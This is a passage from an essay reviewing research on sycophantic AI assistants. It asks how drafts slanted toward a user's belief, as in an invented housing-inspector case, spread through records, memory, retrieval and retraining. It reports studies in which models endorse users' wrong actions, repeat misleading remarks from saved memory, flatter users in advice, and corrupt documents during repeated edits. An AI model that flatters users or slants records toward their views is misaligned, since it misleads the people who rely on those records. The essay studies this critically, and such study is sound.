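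The largest experiment used a task closer to clerical work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors in them. The source table was on the same screen, so checking was easy. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), cites the experiment as evidence of automation bias, but the original paper gives a more mixed picture.

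People caught some kinds of errors much more often than others. They corrected 82% of garbled numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. An unsupported verdict resembles this last kind of error, since every reading in the inspector's note may be accurate.

These experiments don't show that people are worse off with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial of more than 100,000 women in which AI-supported screening raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000. Sánchez notes that the evidence of harm comes from smaller or weaker studies. People also don't always defer to AI. In another trial he reviews, doctors with access to the model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%.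 The doctors with access must have passed over a lot of correct advice, possibly because people take advice more readily when it agrees with them.

### When the draft agrees with its reviewer

A draft slanted toward a reviewer's own view is much less likely to surprise her than a wrong suggestion in a mammography experiment, which may clash with what the radiologist sees in the image. The reviewer is inclined to accept the draft both because a machine wrote it (automation bias) and because she already believes what it says (confirmation bias).

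*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing a machine that simply agrees. In the study, 81 lay participants read descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence. A recorded voice, presented as an AI, then recommended a diagnosis. In half the trials it recommended whatever the participant had just chosen. Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of the trials in which the voice contradicted them and in 1.2% of those in which it agreed.

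That gap alone is no sign of bias, since people have no reason to change their minds when someone agrees with them. The effect on confidence is more worrying, because participants became more confident after agreement but barely less confident after contradiction. They also decided faster after agreement. Some extra confidence would be reasonable if the second opinion were independent, but the researchers had arranged for the voice to agree regardless of the choice, so its agreement carried no information. The same would be true of agreement from a fully sycophantic assistant. However, the experiment can't show whether agreement made participants miss errors, because they were choosing from a short list rather than reviewing a document, and no answer counted as correct.

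Experts may be vulnerable too. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, had 28 pathology professionals estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they did it again with estimates from a real AI model, which was sometimes well off. The researchers modelled each final estimate as

final estimate = *a* × own earlier estimate + *b* × AI estimate + a constant.

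Rosbach and colleagues looked at cases where the professional was wrong both times. When the AI's estimate was more than 15 percentage points from the professional's own, the two carried about equal weight (*a* = 0.47, *b* = 0.43). When the AI was within 15 points and wrong in the same direction, its weight rose to 0.60 and the professional's own fell to 0.25. They call this "false confirmation". The professionals were also more confident when the AI agreed with them.

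The weights are less reliable than they look, because two numbers that lie close together are hard to separate statistically and the researchers used different rules to select the two sets of cases. A study by Rosenbacke, which Rosbach and colleagues summarise, gives a simpler result. Medical professionals judged the risk of recurring ear infections, and when the AI confirmed a wrong diagnosis, almost none of them revised it. Such cases made up two-thirds of all the errors in the study.

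In both medical studies the AI agreed with the person by coincidence, but *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* tested a model that responds to the user's own guess. Participants tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers. Those given random examples that fitted the rule found it nearly five times as often as those given examples by an ordinary assistant. Most of the second group evidently did not correct for how the assistant chose its examples.

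None of these experiments asked people to review a draft that an assistant had slanted toward their own opinion, so the claim that automation bias and confirmation bias add up in this situation is an inference. The inference is plausible because each bias has experimental support and nothing suggests that they would cancel out. The size of the combined effect in written records is unknown.

Selective review could even create a slant where the assistant had none. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant makes 20 random errors about the cause of damp, 10 that wrongly blame landlords and 10 that wrongly clear them. Inspectors who suspect landlords notice and fix eight of the errors that clear a landlord but only three of those that blame one. The review has removed more than half the errors, but seven of the nine that remain wrongly blame landlords.

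### Evidence that reviewers do catch things

Doctors' comments on AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note, give some idea of what reviewers notice in ordinary work. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) collects comments that doctors in a large US hospital system sent about notes from one such product. Of the 390 comments that might concern patient safety, 18.5% were about medication errors, such as a wrong dose, and 15.1% were about missing parts of a discussion, such as the risks of surgery. Others reported invented diagnoses or statements attributed to the wrong person. So reviewers catch omissions as well as false claims, at least when they took part in the conversation and remember it.

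The comments don't show how much reviewers miss. Doctors commented on fewer than 1% of 50,123 consultations, and 415 of the 470 doctors never commented. Dai and colleagues point out that some of them may have corrected errors without reporting them. Only an audit against recordings could find the errors that nobody noticed. None of the eight groups of complaints concerned notes that agreed too readily with the doctor. Such notes may be rare, or doctors may not see them as errors.

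A clinical trial offers stronger evidence that professionals can keep their own judgement. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, assigned 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals to see a specialist with or without first talking to a chatbot. The chatbot took a history and wrote a report with possible diagnoses, which the specialist read before the consultation. The researchers trained a classifier to tell specialists' notes on chatbot patients from those on other patients. It did little better than chance, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.57. Separate comparisons of history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment found no significant differences.

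This is evidence that doctors don't simply absorb whatever a model shows them, but the trial's design made copying difficult. The report appeared on the patient's phone so that specialists couldn't paste it into their notes, and they spent about 15 seconds reading it. Many notes also had blank sections, and a classifier that looks for general differences between two sets of notes could easily miss an occasional change of diagnosis. The chatbot had spoken only to the patient, so it had no doctor's opinion to defer to. The result may mostly show the benefit of having professionals write their own notes, whereas the inspector starts from the assistant's text and has to find a reason to change it.

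### What makes review work better or worse

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) summarises research which found that people defer more to a machine as its output becomes harder to check. Linking each sentence of a note to the photograph or reading behind it would make checking easier, but reviewers can let errors through even with the source in front of them, as the radiologists, the pathologists and the people checking emissions figures all did.

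Reviewers may also let more errors through when correcting them takes effort. Beck and colleagues required half their participants to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. Those participants let more wrong figures through but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66% for the others). For slant, the missed errors are the troubling result. Approving the inspector's note takes one click, but changing the cause to "unknown" may mean rewriting a paragraph and explaining to her manager why the visit didn't establish the cause.

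Evidence is mixed on whether more time helps reviewers. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people given 25 seconds to decide disagreed with wrong AI predictions more often than people given 10. Among the pathologists, a ten-second timer increased reliance on the AI but seemed to weaken the extra influence of advice that agreed with them. In the emissions task, people who spent longer were no more accurate. Extra time probably helps only if the reviewer uses it to look at the evidence, and an inspector could spend it improving the wording instead.

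Experience protects people against some wrong advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans on which an AI had sometimes marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that wasn't there. With these false marks, inexperienced readers rated 23.3% of the scans as clear, down from 63.3% without AI. Very experienced readers rated the same share as clear either way. But experience may help less when the advice agrees with the reviewer's own view. More than half of the pathology professionals in Rosbach and colleagues' study had over 15 years' experience. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a study in which psychologists who rated their own expertise highly were more sceptical of AI suggestions that differed from their opinion. That scepticism wouldn't protect an inspector from a draft that matches her opinion.

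Showing the AI's reasoning can help, though the format matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each, some with advice from GPT-4. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without advice, and they followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time. Those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses followed a wrong first choice 63–80% of the time. Part of the advantage came from the model itself, which was more often right when it reasoned step by step. Still, the result suggests that a note listing "leak, condensation, rain" in that order might not make an inspector think harder about condensation. And if she already accepts the reasons for blaming the landlord, seeing them written out won't show her what is missing.

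Sánchez reports that wrong advice misled even doctors trained in AI, so training is not a sure remedy. Attitudes to AI may matter more. Among the participants whose attitudes Beck and colleagues measured, those more sceptical of AI caught more of the errors. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no difference, perhaps because it was only 75 pence. Dratsch told RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, that making people feel accountable for their decisions can reduce automation bias. That seems likely, but it depends on who holds them to account. An inspector has little to fear from a note that blames the landlord if the inspector's manager also suspects the landlord.

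### When the author is the only reviewer

The inspector suspected a cause for the damp, the assistant turned her suspicion into a finding, and she was the only person who checked it. She is the department's best reviewer for many of the facts because she was in the flat, and she would notice if the draft put the damp in the kitchen or invented a second leak. But she may be the worst person to check the cause, because the draft repeats her own mistake.

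A colleague who doesn't share her suspicion could ask how she knows the landlord neglected a leak, which might lead her to remove an unsupported verdict. But he hasn't seen the wall, so he can't tell that the draft left out a reading unless he opens the source material. His agreement would also be weak evidence that the note is sound. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between reviewers can overstate quality when they have all seen the same machine suggestion.

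The opinion the inspector formed before reading the draft would be a better check, but only if it differed from the draft. If she had written "damp, cause unknown" in her notebook while in the bedroom, she could have compared that note with the assistant's version. But in the example she had already called the damp "another neglected leak", so even a careful comparison would have shown no difference.

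## When slant grows and when it fades as records are reused

A slanted note that nobody rereads does little harm. The argument's third premise is that people and systems reuse records without their source material. The fourth is that the slants lean in the same direction and enter the records faster than anyone corrects them. In the housing example, the slant could have grown or shrunk at each step between the inspector's note and the risk score.

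### A simple model of reuse

The model below is an illustration and doesn't describe any real office. Let *b* be the slant in a department's records, measured as the number of percentage points by which they overstate the share of damp cases that come from neglect. Staff write each round of records partly from the round before, so

*b*(next) = *r* × *b* + *s*.

Here *r*, the carry-over, is the share of the earlier slant that remains in the new records, and *s* is the new slant that assistants and their users add.

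Suppose *s* is 2 points and *r* is 0.8. Starting from accurate records, the slant is 2 points after one round, 3.6 after two and 4.9 after three. It levels off at *s*/(1 − *r*), which is 10 points, because at that level each round removes 2 points and adds 2. The table shows the slant for other values of *r* when *s* stays at 2.

| Carry-over | What it means in an office | Slant after 10 rounds | Long run |
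|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Authors always start from the photographs and readings | 2 | Stays at 2 |
| 0.8 | Authors sometimes check the source material and correct what they find | 8.9 | Levels off at 10 |
| 1 | Authors copy the earlier finding unchanged | 20 | Grows by 2 each round |
| 1.2 | Authors or software strengthen the earlier finding | 51.9 | Compounds |

Slant compounds in the strict sense only when *r* is above 1, as it would be if one author changed "possible neglect" to "probable neglect" and the next changed that to "neglect". People often use "compound" more loosely, for errors that only add up. Even when *r* is above 1, slant can't grow forever, because a department can't attribute more than 100% of its cases to neglect.

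Small changes in carry-over matter most when *r* is close to 1. Raising *r* from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the long-run slant to 20 points, just as doubling *s* would. Carry-over also determines how long old slant lasts. If assistants stopped adding slant, the existing slant would halve about every three rounds at *r* = 0.8, but at *r* = 1 it would never fade.

A real department has no single value of *r*, partly because some kinds of slant survive copying better than others. When software reduces the note to a database field, it drops a word like "appalling" but keeps the verdict.

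### Counting one note five times

Carry-over can exceed 1 even if every author copies faithfully, because a reader may mistake the copies for separate evidence. Suppose the second inspector thinks there is a 20% chance that a landlord neglects his properties, which is odds of 1 to 4. She then reads one report of neglect that is twice as likely to appear if he neglects them as if he doesn't (a likelihood ratio of 2). The report doubles her odds to 2 to 4, a probability of 33%.

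Now suppose the file contains a database entry, a quarterly summary, a risk score, a warning letter and a colleague's briefing, all of which descend from one note. If she treats them as five independent reports, she doubles the odds five times:

1/4 × 2⁵ = 8, or a probability of 8/9 ≈ 89%.

The right answer is still 33%, because the five records together contain no more information than the note did.

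Double counting exaggerates the evidence even when the original note is accurate, and it could just as easily make a reader too sure that a landlord is blameless. The problem is much older than AI. The American intelligence estimate of Iraq's weapons in 2002, for example, relied heavily on a single informant for its claims about biological weapons. But assistants make it easy to produce another summary, letter or briefing. Each new version has its own date, format and wording, so a reader who would recognize five photocopies of a note might mistake five paraphrases of it for separate evidence.

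### How a scientific belief grew through citation

Scientific papers cite the work they rely on, so researchers can measure how a claim spreads. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (BMJ), traced the belief that β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, builds up in and damages the muscles of patients with inclusion body myositis. He found 242 papers that discussed the claim and 675 citations between them.

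Ten of the papers reported relevant experiments. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the claim, and six weakened or refuted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the citations to these experiments. Two of the other six came from the same laboratory, so other scientists were favouring the supportive results, not simply the laboratory.

Much of the belief's apparent support came from papers with no data of their own. Greenberg counted citation paths, the chains that lead from one paper through others to a source, and found that 95% ran through four review articles by a single research group. Some claims also became firmer as later papers cited them. One paper suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it as showing that they came first. Another study found none of the protein in three of five patients and only a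 little in the other two, but three later papers cited it as confirming the claim. In the model's terms, *r* was above 1 at these steps.

In the study, supportive citation paths grew 777-fold between 1996 and 2007, but supportive citations grew only sevenfold. Paths multiply whenever someone adds a link to a chain, so the citation count is a fairer measure of how much the belief spread. The study shows that the belief had more authority than the experiments justified, not that it was false.

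A newer study, *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (Puy, Linga and colleagues, 2025), found the same habits on a larger scale. It examined 3,693 documents connected with two familiar figures: that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and that it takes 70% of the fresh water people withdraw. Between 60% and 80% of citation paths ended in sources that had no supporting data or didn't contain the figure. Only about 1.5% of the documents cited for the figures provided original data.

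The most cited source was Aquastat, a database run by the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization. Its figures for irrigated grain covered just 47 countries and had been carried forward without an update since 1995, which is a carry-over of 1 in a real institution's records.

But reuse did not consistently make claims firmer. Puy and colleagues found that 9% of citation paths turned a hedged claim into a definite one, while about 8% did the reverse. The crop and water figures may not be far wrong, since the available data allow anything from 18% to 50% for crops and from 45% to 90% for water. People can therefore reuse a record for decades without checking its source, as the third premise says, and add little slant in any one direction. Both studies support that premise for scientists, who at least have references to follow, whereas a housing officer reading a risk score may have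 none.

### What happens when models rewrite their own text

Models can distort a text over many rounds even when no user wants them to. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. One text was a news report about a lorry driver who was fined after a load of slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a passing car. After ten rounds through Thai, the report had a bus being fined instead. By the hundredth round, a small car was receiving compensation after a rock hit it. Accuracy fell much more slowly when the other language was French. A stricter prompt and less random word choice also slowed the decline.

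Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested stronger models on tasks closer to office work. They asked a model to make an edit to a document, such as splitting an accounting ledger by type of expense, and then to reverse it. A perfect editor would recover the original every time. After 20 edits, the three best models had corrupted about 25% of the content on average. In a longer test of four OpenAI models, the damage slowed but had not levelled off after 100 edits.

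About 80% of the loss came from a few bad edits that each lowered the score by at least ten points on a 100-point scale, so a department that checked two or three rounds of its own records could easily find nothing wrong. The tested models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones probably do better, since the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 15% to 72% in 16 months. The models also had no user's belief to follow, so the errors are corruption rather than slant. Random damage could even weaken a slant by garbling the verdict.

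Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, come closest to measuring carry-over. Six models rephrased a text, took inspiration from it or continued it, and passed the result on, for 50 steps. The researchers measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long each text was, and fitted a straight line to predict its final value from its initial one:

final = *I* + *c* × initial.

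This has the same form as the model of reuse, and its long-run value is *I*/(1 − *c*). For every model, task and property, the fitted line implied that repeated chains would converge to a fixed value, with no compounding. However, *c* describes a whole chain of 50 steps, so it isn't an estimate of *r* for a single reuse. The models tested are also old, and none of the four properties is accuracy.

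Texts moved more strongly toward a fixed value when the task was looser, with "continue" having the strongest effect and "rephrase" the weakest. That value depended on the model and the task, not on what was true. Toxicity, for instance, soon fell almost to zero. Repeated rewriting would probably remove the word "appalling" from an inspector's record of a flat, even if the flat deserved it. A low carry-over therefore doesn't always bring records back to the evidence, because a model's usual account of damp could replace the inspector's.

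### When a small bias becomes a large one

Carry-over can exceed 1 when an AI system learns from people's judgements. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports an experiment in which 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time, a bias of 3 points. An image classifier trained on their answers chose "sad" 65% of the time, a bias of 15 points. New participants, who showed almost no bias at first, gradually became biased when they saw the classifier's answers after giving their own. By the last block of trials they chose "sad" 61% of the time, a bias of 11 points, compared with 3 in the original group.

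When people learned from other people's answers instead, the bias didn't grow. The quality of the labels explains much of the difference. When Glickman and Sharot trained the classifier on correct labels with a 3-point bias added, it reproduced that bias. When they trained it on random labels with the same 3-point bias, it called every group sad, a bias of 50 points.

If a classifier can't predict the labels from the faces, it will get the most right by always choosing the slightly more common label. Something similar could happen in a database that requires a single cause for each damp case. If neglect seems a little more likely than condensation in every unclear case, a clerk who always enters the most likely cause will enter "neglect" for all of them. Allowing "unknown" would avoid this. The experiment used quick judgements of faces and an image classifier, so its numbers are a poor guide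 to case notes. But it suggests that slant is most likely to compound when evidence is ambiguous, as it often is with damp.

### Saved memory

Many assistants save notes about their users and add them to later conversations. Suppose the inspector tells her assistant in March that a landlord never fixes anything. In October she asks for a note on another of his flats and offers no opinion, but the assistant's memory feature adds her March remark to the request. A belief she stated once can then contribute to *s* in every draft.

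*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) posed factual questions after conversations in which a user had mentioned something misleading. Without access to those conversations, the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74% of questions correctly, and 19% of its answers matched the misleading remark. With each of seven memory systems, accuracy fell to 56–63% and the share of answers matching the remark rose to 32–43%.

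In another test, verified evidence contradicted something the user had said earlier. Even with a memory system that retrieved both every time, Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, answered correctly in only 26% of cases. Asking DeepSeek-V4-Flash "Are you sure?" made its results worse on average, so an inspector who questions a draft this way may get the same mistake again.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports far higher failure rates. The researchers gave 18 models saved notes about a user's beliefs or identity, followed by a question that called for an objective answer. The median model failed on 97.8% of the questions, and the best, GPT-5.2, failed on 59%. But the researchers used a search procedure to find combinations of notes and questions that made models fail, and they counted a failure if any of three answers was sycophantic. The results show that the weakness is widespread,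 but not how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

In their tests of a remedy, software passed on only the saved notes that closely resembled the question. The average rate of sycophantic failures fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use helpful notes rose from 20% to 97%. An assistant that no longer repeats the inspector's opinion of a landlord might also stop giving measurements in metric units, as she had asked.

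### Retrieval from an institution's files

An institution can also connect an assistant to its own files, so that software searches them and adds the most relevant documents to each request. The second inspector might ask for a summary of everything on file about a building before she visits. Her assistant would then draft the summary using the first inspector's note, even if neither inspector had stated a belief.

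Retrieval can weaken slant or preserve it, depending on what it finds. Xiang and colleagues included a plain retrieval system in their tests. When evidence contradicted the user's earlier remarks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 84% of the time with retrieval, compared with 60% when it received the entire conversation. On the factual questions, where the user's misleading remark was not evidence, the model was right 59% of the time with retrieval, compared with 74% with no memory. The system searched a user's conversations rather than case files, but the same could happen with files.

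A housing department's search would probably favour derived records. "Cause: neglect" and the quarterly summary are short texts that match a query about damp, while the photographs may have no searchable text. If the search returns five versions of one note, the assistant may count that note five times, as the second inspector did in the example. In experiments covered earlier, models gave more weight to false claims from apparently credible outside sources than to those from users, and coding agents repeated a published figure they could not reproduce.

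Even files that a task doesn't require can do some damage. When Laban and colleagues removed documents from GPT-5.4's input that were on the same topic but not needed for its edits, its score after 20 edits rose from 71.5% to 77.8%. But neither they nor Xiang and colleagues gave a model a case file that an earlier assistant had slanted, so their results can't provide a value of *r* for retrieval.

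### Retraining on generated records

A department, or the company that supplies its assistant, might train the assistant's next version on old notes. Slant in those notes would then influence drafts about every landlord, including those with no file.

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, studied an extreme version of this with medical records. They trained a language model on real clinical text and had it generate synthetic text. Then they went back to the original model, trained it only on the synthetic text, and had it generate the next batch, repeating this until the fourth generation. Because they restarted from the original model each time, any decline came from the data rather than from accumulated training.

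The generated reports started from 216,307 real radiology reports, and their vocabulary fell from 12,078 words to about 200. By the fourth generation, mentions of masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sample, while common diagnoses such as pneumonia remained. A department that trained a model on its own notes in this way might similarly lose mentions of the unusual causes of damp, which are often the suggestions an inspector most needs.

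In a separate experiment, each generation of a model wrote reports from real chest X-rays but learned only from the previous generation's reports. The rate of false reassurance, where a report declared "no acute findings" despite serious disease, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. Access to the real images didn't prevent this, because the model had learned what to write about them from increasingly generic reports.

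Institutions rarely train a model only on another model's output. They also have older records, new measurements and staff who correct drafts, and He and colleagues acknowledge that real contamination may happen more gradually than in their experiment. Some of their models were also weak before any synthetic text was used. When physicians edited discharge summaries from the model trained only on real ones, they had to revise 57% of the content on average.

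Models degraded far less when real data was mixed into their training. The researchers measured how badly a model predicted real clinical reports, using a score called perplexity (lower is better). Four generations of purely synthetic training raised perplexity 39-fold, to 211.5. It was 8.2 when a quarter of the training data was real and 6.2 when three-quarters was real. Increasing the amount of synthetic text instead raised it to 346.6.

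Including real data gave only partial protection. With a quarter real data, the generated reports still used only 43 different words, or 93 if the researchers also filtered the data for quality. So models that could still handle real reports reasonably well were writing very uniform ones. He et al. suggest that at least 50–75% real data may be necessary, though they expect the threshold to vary. They counted text as real if clinicians had written it without AI, so notes that an inspector has drafted with an assistant and signed fall somewhere between real and generated text.

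### Losing rare cases and spreading beliefs

Model collapse, which He and colleagues studied, is the loss of variety when models train on the output of earlier models. It can happen without a user, because a model generates rare cases less often than they occur, the next model learns from even fewer, and eventually they vanish. Users' beliefs, by contrast, spread when assistants defer to users and the results stay on file, which can happen without any training. Collapse moves records toward whatever is most common, while sycophancy moves them toward whatever the user thinks, so the two would pull an inspector's notes in opposite directions if she had an unusual theory.

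Training can strengthen a common bias before a model shows clear signs of collapse. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained a small model on biographies it had generated and measured the gap between how well it recognised men's and women's occupations. When the model completed the openings of real biographies, the gap rose from 13.2 to 15.8 after one round, while its score on a general knowledge test barely changed. After four rounds the gap was 20.4.

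When the model instead wrote whole biographies after seeing a few examples, the gap rose to 18.8 by the second round but fell back to 13.5 by the fifth. By then, the model's score on the general knowledge test had dropped from 42% to 25%. Another test of stereotypes showed no steady trend. So bias can grow early but doesn't always continue to. The model was also far smaller than those in commercial assistants.

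Each process could plausibly strengthen the other. If most inspectors suspect landlords, their assistants will record neglect more often and other causes less often. Those other causes then become rarer in the next model's training data and more likely to disappear. A model that seldom mentions condensation will give an inspector who suspects neglect less reason to reconsider, so *s* rises. The experiments support parts of this loop, but none included both a user's belief and repeated training, so they can't show whether the loop occurs or how strong it would be.

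### What makes slant shrink

Fresh measurements are the most direct correction. Suppose that in each round staff replace a share *m* of the records with findings based only on new evidence. The model becomes

*b*(next) = (1 − *m*) × (*r* × *b* + *s*).

With *s* = 2 and a carry-over of 1, slant would grow without limit if staff never remeasured any cases. If they remeasure a quarter of the cases each round, it levels off at 6 points. With a carry-over of 1.2, it still levels off, but at 15 points. These results assume that staff choose cases at random and measure them without bias. If they return only to buildings with high risk scores, the buildings they never revisit will keep their old slant.

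An audit works only if the auditor opens the source material. If the auditor just compares the quarterly summary with the database, the two will agree because one came from the other. Regular corrections also limit how many slanted records build up. If 50 new ones enter the files each month and staff fix 5% of those on file each month, the number levels off at 1,000. Staff are then correcting them as fast as they arrive, so the fourth premise is no longer strictly true, but 1,000 slanted records remain. If assistants double the number entering each month, the total will settle at 2,000.

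Users with opposite views can cancel one another's slants. Suppose each round of a file is equally likely to add 2 points toward neglect or 2 points away from it, with a carry-over of 0.8. The average slant across many files will approach zero instead of 10 points, but individual files will still typically be about 3.3 points off in one direction or the other. Slants cancel within a file only when people with different views work on the same records. If inspectors mostly read inspectors' notes and housing officers mostly read housing officers' notes, each group may keep its own slant.

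People with something at stake can contest a record. A landlord who learns that the database lists him as at fault can dispute this with a plumber's invoice. Outsiders can also challenge a practice across a whole sector, as when tenants' complaints led the Housing Ombudsman to criticise landlords who blamed damp on "lifestyle". But a landlord may never learn that he has a risk score, and tenants often have less time and money to dispute a record. If landlords get false findings of neglect removed and tenants rarely challenge false findings about lifestyle, the corrections will slant the totals in the landlords' favour.

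A challenge must also reach later readers. In the citation study, the contrary experiments were already in print, but other scientists mostly ignored them, and nobody refuted them. When Greenberg simulated a network in which papers that supported the claim also cited comparable evidence against it, five of the six neglected papers became leading authorities. Similarly, a plumber's report in a separate folder does little to help a landlord if the database still shows only "cause: neglect".

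### Evidence from real institutions

None of these studies followed an assistant's slant through a real institution's files over time. Greenberg traced claims through decades of real documents, as did Puy and colleagues, but neither study was about AI. The experiments with models covered many rounds of reuse but didn't include an office's mix of staff, complaints and new evidence. To follow slant through a housing department, researchers would need dated versions of its records, the original photographs and readings, and some evidence of what each inspector believed before she asked for a draft.

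Without that, nobody can give realistic values for *r* and *s*. The third premise has good support from cases in which people reused claims for years without checking them. The fourth is much less certain, because it depends on whether a department's staff share a suspicion and how often someone looks at the wall again.

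## How agreeable advice affects individual and group decisions

The argument's fifth premise is that decisions depend on the slanted records. Slant changes only close decisions. Suppose a housing department inspects every landlord with a risk score above 60, and slant adds 3 points to every score (the numbers are invented). If 1,000 landlords' scores were spread evenly between 0 and 100 before the slant, about 30 landlords would be inspected because of it, and the decision would stay the same for the other 970.

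Researchers have tested what people decide after agreeable advice, and two large studies from 2026 appear to contradict each other. No one seems to have tracked how slanted case files affect the decisions people base on them.

### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. They write that the models did so "49% more often" than humans, but this appears to mean 49 percentage points. When users asked for general advice, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher. The models also endorsed 51% of actions that readers of a Reddit forum had judged wrong, where the human rate was zero and a percentage increase would be meaningless. They endorsed 47% of statements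 about harmful or deceptive acts. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an agreeable or a critical chatbot. The table shows how much average ratings after agreeable replies differed from those after critical ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

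| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, reply warm or machine-like | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an agreeable one. The agreeable replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often, which may partly explain their influence.

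Participants trusted a reply less when it was labeled as AI-written, but it influenced them just as much. Agreeable replies had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. That should worry institutions, because an official record probably looks more objective than a chatbot.

None of the experiments included people who received no advice. In the live chat, participants' belief that they were right averaged about 5.2 after agreeable replies and 4.2 after critical ones. Without a no-advice group, it isn't clear how much of that gap comes from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral condition, and they report that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

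### Advice on thirty kinds of decision

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared decisions made with and without chatbot advice. They gave each of 1,510 participants ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to send a stranger, how much to invest in a fund or what a taxpayer owes. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either chatted with an ordinary chatbot, chatted with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning, or had no chat. The chats lasted about three minutes.

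The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, and it tended to agree with and flatter participants in all 30 tasks. Yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Without a chat, their choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. Chatting lowered the choices of those leaning high by 0.11 standard deviations and raised the choices of those leaning low by 0.10, closing about a fifth of the gap (0.22 before rounding). Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the gap to grow.

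With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the participant's leaning, and the gap shrank by only 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Because people can converge on a wrong answer, accuracy matters too, and the ordinary chatbot improved it by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks that had a right answer. The harm from extra sycophancy was therefore mostly the loss of the ordinary chatbot's help, which left people about as far apart as if they had never consulted a chatbot.

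Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, and the researchers found no upward trend in sycophancy since 2024. About three-quarters of the models were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, so the experiment's result is unlikely to come from an unusually candid chatbot. However, a short reply about an investment differs from a case note.

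### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from their comparison groups. If Conlon and Schwardmann had compared only their two chatbots, they would have found that extra sycophancy left people 0.18 standard deviations further apart, which would have sounded similar to Cheng and colleagues' result. Only the comparison with people who had no chatbot shows that useful information outweighed the flattery. Both studies found that more agreeable advice leaves people closer to their original view than less agreeable advice does.

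The type of task also matters. In the imagined disputes, Reddit readers had already judged the user to be in the wrong, so an agreeable reply endorsed a mistake. Someone deciding how much to invest may not be making a mistake, and a chatbot can supply facts they hadn't considered. People in a personal conflict also have their self-image to protect. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could do more harm in politics or personal conflicts, though their experiment found no significant difference between moral and non-moral decisions.

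The studies also differ on whether people want more flattery. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated agreeable replies as better and were 13% more willing to return to the adviser. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale. Both results could be right if people like agreement only up to a point and ordinary chatbots are already that agreeable.

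The housing inspector's situation partly resembles both studies. She has a suspicion to defend, but facts about damp could also change her mind. The assistant would probably mention condensation if she asked why a bedroom wall might be wet, even while agreeing that the landlord sounds careless. But if she only asks it to write up "another neglected leak", the note may list just one cause. The ordinary chatbot's ability to help depended on raising points against the user's leaning, and a finished note may contain none.

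### How a user can discount flattery

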